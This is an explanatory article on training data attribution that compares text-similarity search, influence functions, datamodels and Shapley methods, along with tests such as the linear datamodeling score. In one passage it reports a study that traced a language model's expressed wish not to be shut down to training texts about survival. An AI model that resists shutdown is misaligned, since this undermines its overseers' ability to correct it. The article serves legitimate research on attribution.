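# Training Data Attribution: Methods and Their Reliability for Assigning Credit or Blame

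## What it means to trace a model's behavior to its training data

Training data attribution is the attempt to identify which documents in a model's training set are responsible for something the model does. The language model behind a chatbot gets its abilities, and many of its faults, from trillions of words of web pages, academic papers, code and example conversations. Attribution methods score each document for its part in a particular behavior. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu et al., 2025) lists the main uses as choosing training data, tracing facts back to training documents, attacking and defending models, and building markets for data.

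Suppose a chatbot tells a user that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, which is false, and someone asks the developer which training documents the claim came from. The developer could look for documents that resemble the answer, documents that contain the claim, or documents that caused the chatbot to make it. These searches can return different pages. An article debunking the claim can share almost every word with the chatbot's answer while asserting the opposite. A travel blog that repeats the claim contains it, but the chatbot might have given the same answer without that blog. The cause might be thousands of pages about what people can see from space, none of which mentions both the Wall and the Moon.

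### How a document leaves its mark

A language model is a long calculation that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The adjustable numbers in the calculation are the model's parameters. Training changes them so as to lower the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted a text: the less probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, the higher the loss. To find out which way to move, the training program computes the gradient, a list with one entry per parameter that gives the change in loss for a small change in that parameter. Then it takes a step:

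new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

The program repeats this with the next batch of documents, many thousands of times. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes training as a chain of such updates, each starting from the parameters that the last one left. Attribution is hard because a document slightly changes billions of parameters, every later update starts from the changed values, and the finished model contains no record of which document caused which change.

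Models are trained in stages, which *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents unusually fully because the Allen Institute for AI released the models' data and code along with their weights. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge general collection of text, up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and the updates make highly rated answers more likely. During training, the developers save checkpoints, copies of the parameters at a given moment.

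The Moon claim could have entered at any stage of training. Zhang and colleagues study this as a separate question, asking how the model would behave if the updates from one stage had not happened. The answer narrows the search before anyone scores individual documents.

A document's influence also depends partly on chance. A random seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, including the starting parameters and the order of the documents. Training on the same data with a different seed produces a somewhat different model, in which the same document may matter more or less. For this reason, *Small edits, large models* (2026), a study of how advocacy on Wikipedia affects the values of language models, ran its influence calculation with five seeds for each set of queries.

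### Resemblance and content

Resemblance is the cheapest thing to search for. The standard tool is BM25, a text-search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. For every word in the query it computes

(count in query) × (rarity) × (count in document) ÷ (count in document + K)

and adds up the results. Rarity is log(1 + (N − n + 0.5) ÷ (n + 0.5)), where N is the number of documents and n the number that contain the word, so "Moon" counts for more than "the". K grows with the document's length, which keeps long documents from winning on bulk, and the division means that a tenth repetition of a word adds much less than the first. Nothing about the model enters the formula. BM25 would return the same list for a model that had never trained on any of those documents.

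Search of this kind works on a full training set. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) takes a chatbot's answer, finds long, unusual passages that occur word for word in the training data, and ranks the matching documents with BM25. It searches 3.2 billion documents in about 4.5 seconds per answer. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matches as causes of the output or as evidence for it. The debunking article shows why both warnings are needed.

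*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of attribution. Corroborative attribution looks for sources that support a claim, which requires a judgment about meaning. These sources need not have been in the training data, just as a footnote can cite a book the writer found afterwards. Contributive attribution looks for the training sources that led the model to its output. Worledge, Shen and colleagues argue that anyone investigating misinformation needs both. A method that finds only causes may flag documents with no visible connection to the falsehood, while a list of supporting sources does little to explain why the model produced it.

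Researchers have often failed to distinguish training examples that cause a model to generate a fact from texts that express the fact. *TRAK* (2023), the paper behind an attribution method of the same name, describes fact tracing as finding the examples that cause the output, but the benchmark it uses marks a method correct for returning texts that express the fact.

### Cause, and the leave-one-out effect

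The proper goal of training data attribution is to find what in the training data caused a model's behavior. The output or behavior being investigated is the query, and an attribution is a score for each pair of document and query. A positive score means that the document pushed the model toward the behavior, and a negative score means that it pushed the model away from it.

The usual target for the score is the leave-one-out effect. Remove one document, train the model again from the start, and measure the change:

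leave-one-out effect = loss on the query without the document − loss on the query with it

Suppose the chatbot gives the Moon claim a probability of 0.20, and a model retrained without the travel blog gives it 0.15. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability. It rises from 1.61 to 1.90, so the blog's effect is 0.29. If the probability had stayed at 0.20, the effect would be zero, no matter how plainly the blog stated the claim.

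A score near zero can be misleading when training examples overlap. If two blogs carry the same story, removing either one may change nothing, because the model can still learn the story from the other. Both blogs then score near zero, although together they are responsible for the model's behavior. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, report that related examples often have a joint effect much larger than the sum of their separate effects.

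A method that is better at finding passages that state a fact can be worse at finding passages that make a model more likely to produce it. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal et al., 2024) compared methods for finding the sources of some 5,400 facts among the 365 million web passages used to train a model with 8 billion parameters. BM25 ranked a passage stating the fact in its top ten for 84.5% of the facts, while TrackStar, the paper's own gradient-based method, did so for 51.5%. But when the model was trained for one extra step on each retrieved passage, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer by 2.11% on average, and BM25's by 0.83%. This is only indirect evidence about leave-one-out effects, because adding a step at the end of training is not the same as removing a passage from the start.

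The model's wrong answers are closer to the Moon case. Only 7.1% of the passages that TrackStar ranked highest for these answers supported them, and many of those answers were defensible. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor, while the answer key listed him as a comedian. In one real mistake, the model gave the language of "Présent" as English instead of French. A top-ranked passage for that answer was a web page that repeated "Sorry, this entry is only available in English" many times and contained no false statement about anything French.

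Later work qualifies this comparison but does not overturn it. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that BM25 beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues, 2026) ranked 100,000 documents for each of 100 prompts, once with BM25 and once with an estimate of causal influence. For a model with a billion parameters, the two top-100 lists shared 11% of their documents, compared with 0.1% expected by chance. Similarity is therefore some guide to influence, but a developer who relied on BM25 would miss most of the documents with the highest estimated influence. Some of the gap is probably due to error in the influence estimate, since the overlap fell to 1% with a cruder version of it.

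### Why nobody retrains once per document

The direct way to measure leave-one-out effects is to retrain the model without each document in turn. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the whole training process for the larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion parameters, took about 56 days on 1,024 specialized chips, which would cost $2.75 million at rental prices. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that pretraining alone used about 1,423 megawatt-hours of electricity. The pretraining mix holds 3.87 billion documents, so retraining once for each would cost about $10 quadrillion and take roughly 600 million years on the same machines.

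Even that would not settle the matter, because two models trained on identical data with different random seeds differ a little, and the difference can easily be larger than the effect of one document in four billion. Averaging over several seeds reduces the error, but slowly. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that the number of retrainings grows with the inverse square of the acceptable error, so halving the error takes four times as many.

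Researchers retrain small models hundreds or thousands of times and use the results to check estimates that take less compute. Those estimates fall into four main families.

- **Influence functions** estimate the effect of removing a document from gradients and from the curvature of the loss around the trained parameters. They need no retraining, but they rest on mathematical assumptions that neural networks usually violate.
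- **Datamodels** come from retraining on many random subsets of the data and fitting a simple function that predicts the model's output from the list of documents it trained on. TRAK aims at similar predictions for far less computing, using compressed gradients from a few trained models.
- **Data Shapley** borrows a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work, and scores a document by its average added value over all the orders in which the documents could join the training set. The rule has appealing fairness properties, but Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) left such methods out of *dattri*, their software library, because the repeated retraining rules out large models.
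- **Unlearning-based attribution** starts from the finished model, makes it forget an output or a document, and measures what else changes. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) presents a close relative that trains the model both away from an output and toward it, and finds this more accurate than moving away alone.

Deng, Hu and colleagues classify the methods differently. They group TRAK with influence functions and put methods that follow a document's effect through successive checkpoints in a separate category.

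### From outliers to language models

The oldest of these ideas comes from statistics, where researchers worried that one bad measurement could ruin a result. In ordinary least-squares regression, a single outlier can move the fitted line arbitrarily far. *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) studied how fast an estimate changes as one data point gains a little weight, which is essentially the derivative of the estimate with respect to the data. Other statisticians of the period studied the effect of deleting a point entirely.

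In 2017, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang introduced influence functions to neural networks, testing them on small models. For years afterward, researchers used the method only on models with at most hundreds of millions of parameters. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) reported results for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. One of the outputs it traced was an answer in which a model expressed a wish not to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training passages had little in common with the answer beyond phrases such as "continue existing". For the largest model, the most influential passages were about survival and about humanlike emotions in AI.

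Examples like that are only suggestive, because a passage can look relevant to a model's behavior without having influenced it. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran a controlled test on small models. They trained one model on a full set of texts and another on the same set without any sentences containing a certain grammatical construction or fact. After confirming that the second model had failed to learn it, they checked whether influence scores identified the removed sentences. The high-scoring examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the construction or fact.

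### Credit and blame

Hammoudeh and Lowd say the field's purpose is to apportion "credit (and blame)" among training examples. The same score can be used to assign either, but different errors matter in each case.

Credit concerns who should get acknowledgment or payment. A payment scheme divides a sum among everyone who contributed, so it needs scores that are proportionally accurate even for documents ranked far below the top ten. A writer whose work the method overlooks gets nothing, and an inflated score for a worthless document reduces everyone else's payment. Small contributions also count, since Anthropic found that although a small fraction of the data carries most of the influence on a typical output, the rest is spread thinly over a great many documents. Participants also have a financial incentive to manipulate their own scores, which *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When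 Learning Is Distributed* (2026) observes the literature has rarely considered.

*Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models* (2026) uses a formal rule that, roughly, requires a system either to credit a document or to produce nearly the same range of outputs as it would have without that document. The rule protects contributors from being denied credit they deserve, but it doesn't prevent undeserved credit, since a system that credited every document every time would satisfy it.

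Blaming training data can mean finding what to remove or deciding who is at fault. If the developer only wants to remove whatever causes the Moon claim, missing a cause is the worse mistake, because the claim may survive the next training run. Removing a few hundred harmless pages as well makes almost no difference in a set of four billion. If the aim is to decide who is at fault, say because someone may have planted false documents on purpose, a wrong accusation is the worse mistake. A high score is weak grounds for an accusation, because a page can contribute to a wrong answer even though its publisher did nothing wrong, as may well have happened with the page that included repeated apologies for being available only in English.

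## Stating the question and choosing a test for the answer

Before computing any scores, a developer who wants to know where the Moon claim came from must decide what counts as a source, which change to the training data to imagine, and how to measure the claim in the model. Different choices can put different documents at the top of the ranking. They also affect how to check the ranking, because each test compares a method's scores with one particular kind of evidence.

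### The unit, the counterfactual and the measure

The unit of attribution is whatever receives a score. Most researchers score individual training examples, but the survey by Deng and colleagues also covers scores for single tokens, broader concepts, groups of examples and whole datasets. The choice of unit should depend on how the result can be used. A developer deciding which pages to delete needs a score for each page, whereas a payment scheme needs a figure for each author or publisher. Adding up the scores of an author's documents gives the right figure only if the documents' effects are additive, which they often are not.

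The unit also has to fit the way the training program divides the text. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* describes small models trained on overlapping blocks of 256 tokens, with a new block starting every 128 tokens. Removing one block from the middle of a book doesn't remove any text from training, because the previous block contains the removed block's first half and the next block contains its second half.

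The counterfactual is the imagined change to the training set. The leave-one-out effect concerns the removal of one document, and it has a direct counterpart for groups:

leave-group-out effect = loss on the query without the group − loss on the query with it

Someone choosing new training data will care more about the effect of adding documents, which is not simply the reverse of removing them. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect of removing a group as the sum of its members' separate effects plus a correction for how they interact. When the same group is added instead, only the sum changes sign. Suppose two nearly identical blogs make the Moon claim more likely, with separate effects that sum to 0.6 and a correction of 0.2. Removing both would raise the loss on the claim by 0.8, while adding another copy of each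 would lower it by only 0.4.

The usual measure of behavior is the loss on one output, but much of a sentence's loss is unrelated to the claim it makes. A page of directions to the Great Wall might make the words "the Great Wall of China" more probable, and so get a positive score for the Moon claim. To correct for this, Sindlinger and colleagues score each training example for a correct sentence and for an incorrect one that differs only in the property under study, then take the difference. The developer could do the same with the Moon claim and its denial. If the page of directions scores 0.3 for both, the difference is zero.

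The scale of the measure also matters, because the loss hardly changes when the model already gives an answer a probability near 1. If the probability rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the loss falls by only 0.009, while the log-odds, log(p ÷ (1 − p)), rise by 2.3. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses log-odds in its classification experiments, and *TRAK* uses a similar quantity. Chang and colleagues tried several measures on language models and got the best results with the plain loss, so a measure that suits image classifiers may not suit text.

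### When the seed matters more than the document

Changing the random seed can affect a model more than removing one training example, even when the training set is tiny. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured this on image classifiers small enough to retrain without each image in turn. One network learned to recognize handwritten digits from 150 images. They trained it from ten random starting points, kept five checkpoints from each run, and compared the results with and without each image.

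For each of 135,000 pairs of a training image and a test image, Nguyen and colleagues computed a p-value, which is the probability of measuring an effect at least as large as the one observed if the true average effect were zero. Researchers commonly want a p-value below 0.05 before they call an effect real. The average was 0.33 for these images of digits and 0.69 in a similar experiment with 500 small photographs. Most of the noise came from the starting parameters. When they fixed those and varied only the order of the images, the averages fell to 0.025 for the digits and 0.49 for the photographs. More complex models were noisier. With the starting parameters still fixed, one extra layer raised the average for the digits to 0.37, and a large vision transformer raised it to 0.79.

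A minority of pairs showed a stable effect, and Nguyen and colleagues advise trusting attribution scores only for pairs like these. That advice is hard to follow for a chatbot, because each digit in the study was one of 150 training images, a far larger share of the data than any web page has in a modern training set.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) argues instead that such noise can make even a sound method's scores fail to match the results of leave-one-out retraining. Removing one example from a large set barely shifts the range of models that training could produce, so detecting the shift takes many runs.

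They propose attributing changes in that whole range, not only in its average. In one small regression problem, removing a certain data point moved the average prediction only modestly but made predictions from different seeds scatter much more widely. The same could happen with the Moon claim. Suppose every seed gives the claim a probability of 0.20 when a certain blog is in the training set. Without the blog, half the seeds give 0.02 and half give 0.38. The average is still 0.20, but some models now almost never make the claim and others make it often.

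*MAGIC* (2025) points out that most methods predict how a newly trained model would behave on average, not how one existing model would have behaved with different data. The effect on an existing model is well defined if only the training data changes and the seed and every other random choice stay fixed. This effect is the relevant one for a complaint about a chatbot already in use, because the complaint concerns that particular chatbot. For payments, an average over seeds seems fairer, since an author's income should not depend on the developer's choice of seed.

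### Why effects do not add up

Even with all the noise averaged away, the effects of removing documents one at a time may not add up to the effect of removing them together. In the earlier case of two blogs with the same story, suppose the chatbot gives the Moon claim a probability of 0.20 if it trained on at least one of the blogs, and 0.05 if it trained on neither. Each blog's leave-one-out effect is zero, but the effect of removing both is log(0.20 ÷ 0.05), or 1.39.

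Influence functions cannot represent this difference. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) explains that the influence of a group on a test prediction is the sum of its members' influences. The formula extrapolates from a tiny reduction in each document's weight, and at that scale the interactions between documents vanish.

In linear regression, Hu and colleagues could work out the size of the discrepancy exactly. If a data set contains c identical copies of a point, then

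effect of removing all c copies ÷ effect of removing one = c(1 − h) ÷ (1 − ch)

Here h is the point's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the point pulls the fitted line toward itself. With three copies and a leverage of 0.3, removing all three has 21 times the effect of removing one. Hu and colleagues call this amplification. They also describe cancellation, in which removing either of two points alone has a large effect, but removing both changes the prediction less than removing just one.

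*Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) likewise shows that observations with little influence individually can have a lot of influence together. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (2022) gives a case where a group's influence is exponentially larger than the sum of its members' influences.

A single score per document cannot capture all of this, because a document's contribution depends on which other documents are present. A score can at most average that contribution over some set of situations, and methods differ in which set they use. Data Shapley's average, for example, gives identical blogs equal shares of their joint effect.

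### The linear datamodeling score

*TRAK* introduced the linear datamodeling score, which has become a standard test of attribution methods. The experimenter draws random subsets of the training data, all the same size, trains a model on each, and records each model's output on a query. The method's prediction for each model is the sum of the scores of the documents in its subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predictions and the recorded outputs, averaged over many queries. It runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means the method ranked the models correctly for every query.

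This example uses four documents, with scores of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2, and four subsets of two documents each. The output is the log-odds of the behavior, so a higher number means the behavior is more likely.

| Documents in the subset | Predicted output | Predicted rank | Output after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.7 | 2 | 2.3 | 1 |
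| 2 and 4 | 0.1 | 3 | 1.1 | 3 |
| 3 and 4 | −0.1 | 4 | 0.9 | 4 |

The ranks differ by one place for two of the subsets, so the squared differences sum to 2. With n subsets and no ties, the rank correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 12 ÷ 60 = 0.8

The predicted outputs are far from the actual ones, but only their order counts.

No method that adds up scores could have reached 1 in this example. Document 3 must score higher than document 2 to rank the subset with documents 1 and 3 above the one with documents 1 and 2, but it must score lower to rank documents 2 and 4 above documents 3 and 4. Either the documents interact or the seeds added noise. Hu and colleagues object more generally that a high linear datamodeling score might reflect a better method, or just one that fits the questionable assumption that effects add up.

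Seed noise also pulls the score toward zero. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, compared how much an output varies when the seed changes with how much it varies when the subset changes. The ratio of the two variances was 3.43 for a classifier of small photographs, 0.39 for a small language model trained on Wikipedia articles, and 0.19 for a model that judges whether a passage answers a question. For ordinary correlation, which behaves much like rank correlation here, the result is

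measured correlation = true correlation ÷ √(1 + ratio ÷ number of seeds per subset)

A method that made perfect predictions would score about 0.48 on the photographs with one seed per subset and 0.77 with five, a common choice. It would score 0.96 on the Wikipedia model with five seeds. A score of 0.5 is therefore a much better result on the photographs than on the Wikipedia model.

Repeating the whole evaluation does not reveal this problem, because if noise shrinks the score by the same proportion every time, the repeated scores will be similar but all too low. The small error bars that Deng and colleagues reported when they built *dattri*, across five training seeds and across five collections of subsets, therefore don't rule it out. Vary and colleagues train at least two models per subset, estimate the variance due to the seed, and subtract it. With two seeds per subset, they could reproduce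 the usual five-seed score with a half to a fifth as many retrainings. Using too few subsets also biases the score. After correcting for that, they could estimate the photograph classifier's score as accurately with 32 subsets as with 96 uncorrected.

### Tests that look at the top of the list

A removal test deletes the highest-scored documents, retrains the model, and measures how much the behavior weakens. Deleting the same number of random documents gives a baseline, because any retraining changes the output somewhat. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* applies the test to four texts generated by a small model trained on books, deleting the top 20, 50 or 100 blocks, at most 0.6% of the training set. The measured effect includes any interactions among the deleted documents. The test does not measure the accuracy of scores further down the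 list.

The tail-patch test, which Chang and colleagues used to compare TrackStar with BM25, does not require retraining, so it is practical for large models. The experimenter starts from the finished model, takes one training step on a single high-scoring document, and records how much the probability of the answer rises. The experimenter repeats this from the same finished model for each of the query's top ten documents and averages the results. The test gives only indirect evidence about the effect of removing a document from the training data.

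Small changes to the procedure can matter. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* takes one step on all the top documents together and counts the size of the change in either direction, on the grounds that influence on open-ended text can go both ways. A method could therefore score well by finding documents that make an output less likely. That is acceptable for measuring how closely documents and outputs are connected, but anyone assigning blame needs to know the direction.

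Retrieval tests check whether a method finds documents that the experimenter already knows to be relevant. The cleanest way to know is to plant relevant documents in the training data, such as pages that state an invented fact found nowhere else. Two common measures are recall at ten, the share of queries with a relevant document in the top ten results, and mean reciprocal rank, the average across queries of 1 ÷ (rank of the first relevant document). If the first relevant document ranks first for one query and fourth for another, the mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 1/4) ÷ 2 = 0.625.

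Test results can depend heavily on the number of documents searched. Chang and colleagues' version of TRAK had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 when each query came with 300 irrelevant candidates, but 0.001 when it had to search 19.6 million sentences. They attributed most of the failure to the measure TRAK used and to its lack of adjustment for the size of each document's gradient. The small test had not revealed either weakness.

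A retrieval test also needs evidence that the planted documents had an effect. For Sindlinger and colleagues, the evidence was that only the model trained with the relevant documents preferred the correct sentence to every incorrect alternative. Even then, other documents may have contributed, and if they did, a method that correctly ranks them highly gets a lower score.

The last test is detecting mislabeled data. The experimenter changes the labels on some training examples, such as marking pictures of cats as dogs, and counts how many of them a method ranks among the most harmful. *TRAK* accepts such tasks as a useful proxy but warns that the results may depend heavily on the task's details. Mislabeled examples also tend to have a high loss, so sorting the examples by loss could do well without estimating influence.

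### Passing one test and failing another

The clearest disagreement is between finding documents that state a fact and finding documents that make a model more likely to produce it. As the previous section described, BM25 won on the first and lost on the second. Its choice of passages is only part of the reason. In a separate experiment, Chang and colleagues ran the tail-patch test on Wikipedia sentences already known to state each fact. These sentences raised the probability of the answer by 0.52% on average, compared with 0.90% for the sentences that their own method chose. A method with a perfect score on the retrieval test would therefore have had a mediocre score on the tail-patch test.

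A method can also do well on tail-patching and badly on removal. In one experiment with the handwritten digits, Nguyen and colleagues compared influence functions and two simpler gradient methods on both tests. The scores correlated with the effect of one additional training step, but the scores averaged over seeds did not correlate with the leave-one-out effect. An additional step changes the finished parameters only slightly, whereas leaving an example out can alter the whole course of training. The tests sometimes agree. In the removal test on four generated texts, the best method also did well on tail-patching, but four texts are too few to be conclusive.

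Common facts may cause a further mismatch. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model learns these facts early, after which their gradients become small. An extra training step on a document stating such a fact would then change the model little at the end of training, even if the model learned a lot from that document at the start.

The tests differ most on duplicates. A method that estimated leave-one-out effects perfectly would give each of the two Moon blogs a score of zero, so it would fail a removal test that requires both to be ranked at the top. Under the linear datamodeling score, if each subset contains a random half of the data, about half of the subsets lack the second blog, and in those the first has its full effect of 1.39. In the others it has no effect, so the best score for it is the average, about 0.69. With ten copies, only about one subset in 512 lacks all of the other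 nine, so the best score for each copy is too small to detect among the seed noise, and their effect would show only if all ten were removed.

Even an accurate ranking of individual documents can be a poor guide to choosing a set, because the documents with the highest scores tend to resemble one another. In Heo and colleagues' experiments with small models, choosing the top examples by ordinary influence scores produced sets drawn from only a few categories, and models trained on these sets did worse than models trained on randomly chosen examples.

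### Matching the test to the purpose

For credit, the linear datamodeling score is the most relevant of these tests because it covers every document, not just the top ten. It is not enough for setting payments, though. All the subsets are the same size, so adding a constant to every document's score raises every prediction equally and leaves their ranking unchanged. Suppose a scheme pays in proportion to positive scores. The four documents in the worked example would get 60%, 30%, 10% and nothing. If each score were 0.5 higher, the linear datamodeling score would still be 0.8, but the shares would be 39%, 29%, 21% and 11%, and the last payment would go to a document that had weakened the behavior. Anyone testing a payment scheme should also remove all of one author's work, retrain with several seeds, and compare the size of the resulting change with the score the scheme gave that author.

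The removal test suits debugging because the developer wants the behavior to stop. If documents interact, it helps to work in rounds, deleting the highest-scored document, retraining and computing new scores each time. Hu and colleagues found that this beat choosing all the deletions from a single list of scores in all their comparisons, although a bad first choice can still lead to a poor set of deletions and each round requires another retraining. If the model is too large to retrain, the developer can use tail-patching to narrow down the suspect documents, then test those by removal on a smaller model.

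A method used to decide whether someone planted false documents needs a retrieval test that includes many innocent pages on the same subject. The test should measure how many of those pages the method ranks alongside the planted ones. Recall at ten does not measure this, since it counts a query as a success even if nine of the top ten documents are innocent.

The goal of data cleaning is to find mislabeled examples, so it does not much matter whether the score that finds them estimates influence well. Artificial errors used in the test should resemble real ones, because labels changed at random may be easier to spot than the consistent mistakes of one careless annotator, which the model can learn as if they were a rule.

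## Estimating removal effects with influence functions

Influence functions estimate leave-one-out effects by calculating how the trained model's parameters would differ if one document had counted slightly less in training. The estimate is usually very good for simple statistical models, but researchers have argued since 2020 about how far to trust it for neural networks. Much of the argument is about what the formula estimates.

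### Deriving the formula

Write θ for the model's parameters and n for the number of training documents. Training looks for the θ that minimizes the average loss over all n documents. Now reduce the weight of one document, z, by a small amount ε, so that training minimizes

average loss − ε × (loss on z)

This is the original problem when ε is 0, and setting ε to 1/n removes the document from the average.

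1. At the original minimum, the gradient of the average loss is zero. At the new minimum, it must equal ε × (gradient of z), so that the two terms cancel.
2. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move. A short shift therefore takes the gradient of the average loss from zero to Hessian × shift, which gives Hessian × shift = ε × (gradient of z).
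3. Multiplying both sides by the inverse Hessian and setting ε to 1/n gives the effect of removal on the parameters: shift ≈ inverse Hessian × (gradient of z) ÷ n.
4. A small shift changes the loss on the query by the query's gradient times the shift.

Together these give the influence function:

influence of z on the query ≈ (query gradient) × (inverse Hessian) × (gradient of z) ÷ n

The gradient of the loss on z points in the direction that makes the model worse at predicting z. At the minimum of the training loss, the gradients for all the documents sum to zero. Removing z upsets this balance, so the minimum moves roughly in the direction of z's gradient. It moves farther in directions where the loss curves less, and multiplying the gradient by the inverse Hessian accounts for this.

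A positive result means that the document supported the behavior, as with the leave-one-out effect. Koh and Liang's original formula begins with a minus sign because it gives the effect of increasing a document's weight, as Sindlinger and colleagues point out. Some later papers keep the minus sign, so a document that supports the behavior gets a negative score. Many papers also leave out the division by n, which does not affect the ranking.

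### A case small enough to check by hand

Suppose a model has a single parameter, θ, and always predicts θ. If it is trained on the data 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and the loss on each data point x is ½(θ − x)², the best θ is the mean, 4. Removing 10 lowers the mean to 2.5, so the true shift in θ is −1.5.

The gradient of the loss on the point 10 is θ − 10, which is −6 at θ = 4. Each point's loss has a second derivative of 1, so the Hessian of the average loss is also 1. The formula therefore gives −6 ÷ 1 ÷ 5 = −1.2. This is smaller in magnitude than the true change of −1.5 because the formula uses the curvature of all five points, including the removed one. The remaining four supply only 0.8 of that curvature, and correcting for this gives −1.2 ÷ 0.8 = −1.5.

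Now let the query be the number 3, with a loss of ½(θ − 3)². The loss is 0.5 at θ = 4 and 0.125 at θ = 2.5, so the true change is −0.375. The query's gradient at θ = 4 is 1, so the formula gives 1 × −1.2 = −1.2. This is impossible because the loss starts at 0.5 and cannot go below zero. The formula treats the slope as fixed at 1, but the slope shrinks to zero at θ = 3 and then changes sign. The resulting error is much larger than the error in the estimated shift, and the two partly cancel. Correcting only the shift would give −1.5, which is further from the true change.

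Both errors shrink quickly as the data set grows. If we remove a point at 10 from a set of 1,000 points with a mean of 4, the formula predicts a change of −0.006 in the query loss, and the true change is −0.00599. If a model trained on billions of web pages were as simple as this one, neither error would matter much when estimating the effect of removing one page.

### What neural networks break

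The derivation assumes that training reached a true minimum, that the Hessian has an inverse, and that the change to the training set is small. Removing one document from a large set meets the third assumption, but the other two usually fail.

Developers often stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, to save computing or avoid overfitting, so the gradient in step 1 is not zero. A large network can also have more parameters than it needs to fit its data, so many parameter settings fit equally well. The curvature is zero along the directions that connect these settings, which means the Hessian cannot be inverted. In other directions the curvature may be negative, in which case the model is not at a minimum. Even a fully trained network has many possible minima, and which one it reaches depends on where it started.

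The usual fix is damping, which adds a small number λ to the curvature in every direction before inverting. With λ = 0.25, the estimated shift in the example shrinks from −1.2 to −6 ÷ 1.25 ÷ 5 = −0.96. Damping has the same effect as a penalty on moving away from the trained parameters. λ is hard to choose because there is seldom a known right answer to tune it against. Deng and colleagues report that too small a value can seriously reduce accuracy.

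A second fix replaces the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix. A network's loss has curvature partly because the loss is a nonlinear function of the outputs, and partly because the outputs are a nonlinear function of the parameters. The Gauss–Newton matrix includes only the first source of curvature. For common losses, this matrix never has negative curvature, but it can still be flat in some directions, so it still needs damping.

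Neither repair helps with the shrinking gradients of material that the model learned early. As a result, documents that the model already predicts with confidence get scores close to zero, which Deng and colleagues call the low-loss penalty.

### The fragility dispute

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence estimates with the results of retraining on progressively larger networks. The first was a flower classifier small enough for them to compute the Hessian exactly. The rank correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.97 when they trained it with weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values, and 0.51 when they trained it without. Widening a similar network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

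For handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters and 0.22 for the much deeper ResNet-50. These figures cover only the 40 training images with the highest scores for one test image, and the correlation also varied with the choice of test image. Weight decay sometimes helped, but on small color photographs it lowered a ResNet-18's correlation from 0.69 to 0.42.

Basu and colleagues' largest experiment used ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training photographs, and found correlations below 0.15. It also revealed a problem with using retraining to check the estimates. When they trained the original model a little longer on all the images, the loss on one of the two test photographs changed by 0.679. Retraining without an image mixes this drift with the effect of the removal. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and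 colleagues (2023) reexamined the experiments and traced part of the apparent fragility to the way researchers test the method.

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) divided the difference between an influence estimate and the result of full retraining into five parts.

1. The warm-start gap: full retraining begins from the original starting parameters, but the formula describes small movements away from the trained ones. The two can end in different minima.
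2. The proximity gap: damping holds the parameters near their trained values, and retraining does not.
3. The non-convergence gap: if the original training stopped early, further training improves the model's fit to everything else as well as removing the document's effect.
4. The linearization error: the formula replaces curves with straight lines, as in the hand-worked example.
5. The solver error: computing the inverse Hessian approximately adds mistakes of its own.

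In networks trained for several tasks, the first three accounted for most of the difference. Bae and colleagues do not count those three as errors, because they arise from asking a different question. The question that the formula does answer is how the trained model would change if it had to fit one document worse while keeping its other predictions as they are. They named the result the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. It consists of the parameters that minimize

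(average mismatch with the trained model's own predictions) − (loss on z) ÷ n + ½λ × (squared distance from the trained parameters)

For squared loss, the mismatch is half the squared difference between the old prediction and the new one. For other losses, it is a related measure called the Bregman divergence.

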